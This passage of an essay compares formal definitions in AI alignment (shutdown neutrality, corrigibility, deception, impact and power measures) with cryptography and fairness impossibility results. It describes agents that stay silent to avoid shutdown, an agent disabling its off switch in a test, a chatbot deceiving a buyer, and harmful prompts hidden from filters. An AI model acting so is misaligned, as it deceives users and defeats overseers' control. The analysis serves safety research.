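We can change the example but keep its numbers to show that neutrality doesn't imply shutdown instructability. Suppose the agent's work in the second step always does people more harm than good, but people don't know this. If the agent keeps quiet, it makes a paperclip in the first step, and there is a 90% chance that people let it continue. If it spends the first step warning them, it makes no paperclip, and the chance falls to 10%. A neutral agent that cares only about paperclips keeps quiet, for the same reason that it didn't resist. But people then fail to ask for a shutdown 90% of the time when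 they should, so the agent doesn't ensure vigilance, which shutdown instructability requires.

An agent that also valued keeping people informed might give the warning. But *The Shutdown Problem* forbids the warning if it counts as trying to get the button pressed. In that case, no agent can satisfy both definitions when only a warning would prompt people to act. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the ban on causing shutdown requests from his own version because he doesn't assume that an agent on course for catastrophe should avoid encouraging its own shutdown.

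Neutrality also shares a fault with utility indifference. In the example of the coin and the arm, suppose that the agent gets the coin's reward only if it is still running, and that people might press the button anyway. The agent gets nothing if its life is short, but if its life is long, it gets 10 with the arm and 5 on average without it. So a neutral agent builds the arm if doing so uses no resources. Thornley discusses a related case, in which an agent that resists and survives takes this as evidence of its own power and so expects to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Neutrality then doesn't determine what the agent will do. He expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because resistance uses up resources.

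The word "competently" is also ambiguous. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to choose at random between different lengths of life. In one of the small grid games that Thorstad describes, agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only about half the time. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because the paper compares each agent with the best possible result for a game of that length. The neutral agent does worse if we count coins, and adding coins to the longer game can make the gap as large as we like.

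Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not having paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Thornley answers similar cases by saying that this reasoning is wrong only for someone who prefers to stay out of jail, and that his agent doesn't prefer the longer life. That seems right about the agent, but its owner may well prefer the extra coins.

### Other definitions, and what nobody has compared

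*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends the requirements of Soares and colleagues to many steps and adds that the agent must not gradually erode human control. Nayebi gives the agent five utilities, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task, and weights them so that the task can never outweigh safety. In the one-step case, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every irreversible act incurs the largest possible penalty.

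Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent, because an obedient assistant can do harm under a careless supervisor and a helpful one can ignore the off switch. But if the supervisor is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, his system satisfies Carey and Everitt's definition, and he uses their theorem to show that it benefits people. Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure that the supervisor is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes it.

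Neither Carey and Everitt's definition nor the list from 2015 implies the other. An agent that always shuts itself down immediately is obedient, and its supervisor never has a reason to ask for anything, so it is shutdown instructable as long as its absence does no harm. But it fails the fifth requirement because it never pursues its ordinary goal. Conversely, an agent can meet all five requirements while its supervisor is asleep, but it is not shutdown instructable then because the supervisor is not vigilant.

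Apparently no one has compared Thornley's and Nayebi's definitions in print, or related either to the one in Hudson (2025), *Corrigibility Transformation*, under which a goal is corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. Hudson turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one by having the agent pursue the reward it would expect if it could prevent changes without penalty. Nayebi proves that maximizing a single reward over time can't satisfy all five of his requirements in every environment where the agent can tamper with its reward. That theorem doesn't cover Hudson's agent, which is short-sighted and doesn't maximize anything over time.

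Newer papers add further variants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a fourth condition to the three, requiring that an agent's preferences about shutdown and its other preferences not depend on each other. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the term "structural incorrigibility" for a different defect, in which a system that modifies itself loses the capacity to learn from correction. Such a system might still shut down promptly whenever asked.

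### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward, Francesco Belardinelli, Francesca Toni and Tom Everitt defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Under their definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. They infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it knew the claim to be true, and it intends a result if it would have acted differently had the result been guaranteed anyway.

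Nayebi's rule about truth requires every sentence the agent produces to be true. An agent can follow this rule and still deceive someone under Ward and colleagues' definition, or break it without deceiving anyone. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot knows that a car has a cracked engine, and truthfully tells a buyer that the car passed its inspection last week. The bot follows Nayebi's rule, but it deceives the buyer if it means to suggest that the engine is sound. If the bot sincerely reports a mileage that someone else has falsified, it breaks the rule but does not deceive the buyer.

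Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues suggested in *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (2024) measuring deception by the listener's regret, which can mean how much worse off the conversation leaves them. By that measure, a comforting lie that benefits the listener isn't deceptive, although it is under Ward and colleagues' definition. In 2025 Abdulhai and colleagues compared a newer measure, based on how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, with five existing ones in four kinds of dialogue. The new measure agreed best with people's judgments of what was deceptive. This kind of evidence is hardly available for encryption, because everyone has experience of being misled but few people have useful intuitions about ciphertexts.

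### Impact and power

A robot that fetches a box shouldn't smash a vase on the way, but its designers can't list everything it should leave alone. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalizes an action for each situation that becomes harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. In 2020, Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published attainable utility preservation, which instead penalizes any change, including an improvement, in how well the robot could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues later defined POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do on average if its goal were chosen at random.

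These measures can disagree even in a simple building. Suppose it has ten rooms and a robot can enter six of them. For attainable utility, let each room correspond to one auxiliary goal, which is to be in that room. For POWER, let each room have a random value between 0 and 1, and let a very patient robot settle in the best room it can reach. If it can reach k rooms, the best one is worth k/(k + 1) on average.

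| Action | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty | Change in POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a master key that opens the other four rooms | 0 | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Go through a one-way door, losing two rooms and gaining two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Brick up two rooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

Relative reachability treats copying the key as harmless, because the robot can still go everywhere it could before. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it rates copying the key as twice as bad as bricking up two rooms. Turner and colleagues included gains deliberately. When they tested a version that penalized only losses, the agent disabled its off switch, since staying on increases what it can do.

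The disagreement seems to come from two worries, one about damage and the other about an agent becoming too capable of getting its way. Someone who worries only about damage has no reason to object to the key.

Turner and colleagues also proved that for most goals, in a certain mathematical sense, the best strategy tends to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Training doesn't pick goals at random. This objection affects predictions based on POWER more than the use of POWER as a measure, but the measure also depends on which goals we average over, and the definition doesn't specify them.

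### Fairness, where the definitions conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated as higher risk did reoffend.

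Both sides could be right about the numbers. In a group of N people, let p be the base rate, the share who reoffend. The program flags pN × (1 − miss rate) of these people correctly, and it wrongly flags (1 − p)N × (false-positive rate) of the others. Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, so the number wrongly flagged divided by the number correctly flagged is (1 − precision)/precision. Putting these together gives an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

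false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, if two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and both have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, their false-positive rates are 20% and 5%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
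|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. Wrongly flagging 160 people in the second group instead of 40 would raise its false-positive rate to 20%, but would lower its precision to 50%.

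Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for programs that give each person a score between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score y in both groups, and people who don't should have the same average score x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

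(1 − p)x + py = p.

If y is below 1, we can rearrange this to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, x must be 0, and the program predicts perfectly. In every other case, no scores meet all three conditions.

This is worse than a failure of equivalence, because satisfying one condition means violating another. When two definitions of secure encryption differ, a designer can often satisfy both by meeting the stronger one.

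A conflict between definitions of fairness could mean that "fair" stands for several concepts, or that one of the definitions is wrong. The first explanation seems plausible because people can reasonably want different things from a rating. A judge wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a harmless defendant wants the same chance as any other harmless person of escaping suspicion.

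The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that, of the standard statistical conditions, only calibration can be necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and who have been sorted into two rooms. A program predicts each toss from that coin's bias alone, which is surely fair. In room A, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. In room B, the figures are 60% and 40%. The program predicts heads for every coin that favours heads. Of the tosses that land tails, it wrongly predicted heads for 20% in room A and 40% in room B. Its precision also differs, at 80% in room A and 60% in room B. The biases, used as scores, are calibrated in both rooms.

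His example is persuasive about coins but applies less clearly to defendants, because people don't come labelled with their chance of reoffending, and the data used to estimate it may reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. Either way, settling the question took an argument about what fairness is. The impossibility theorems show that we can't satisfy all the conditions at once, but not which one to give up or whether they ever described the same thing.

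### Comparisons with cryptography

People who compare alignment with cryptography have mostly borrowed habits and tools from it. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, contrasts guarding a file of passwords with storing only their hashes, which leaves no password file to steal. *Corrigibility* applies the same thinking to penalties for deception, comparing them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. An agent that wants to deceive people will search for ways around any penalty, so Soares and colleagues would rather build one that never has an incentive to deceive.

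Cryptographic methods can also be used to prove results about AI systems. Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security, co-wrote *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The paper proves, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in a prompt that the model has enough computing time to decode but the filter does not. The theorem takes as given which outputs are harmful, which alignment researchers would still need to define.

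In a 2022 lecture, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had asked him for a complexity-theoretic formalization of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson could only promise to keep thinking about it. Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that alignment should mean reliable and reasonable compliance with instructions and rules, not love of humanity. Researchers will have to agree on which of these they are trying to define before anyone can prove that two definitions of alignment are equivalent.

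Others doubt that there is one notion to define. Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that an AI system could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can all differ from one another. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would have to negotiate. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the assumption that people would agree on values if they reasoned for long enough.

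If they are right, nobody will find a definition of alignment that covers every system, though exact definitions for particular roles would still be possible. Katz and Lindell's template for security also leaves a blank for the break the adversary must not achieve, and cryptographers fill it in differently for encryption and signatures. Alignment is difficult to define because people disagree about how to fill in the blank even for a single role, such as an assistant that someone may want to switch off.
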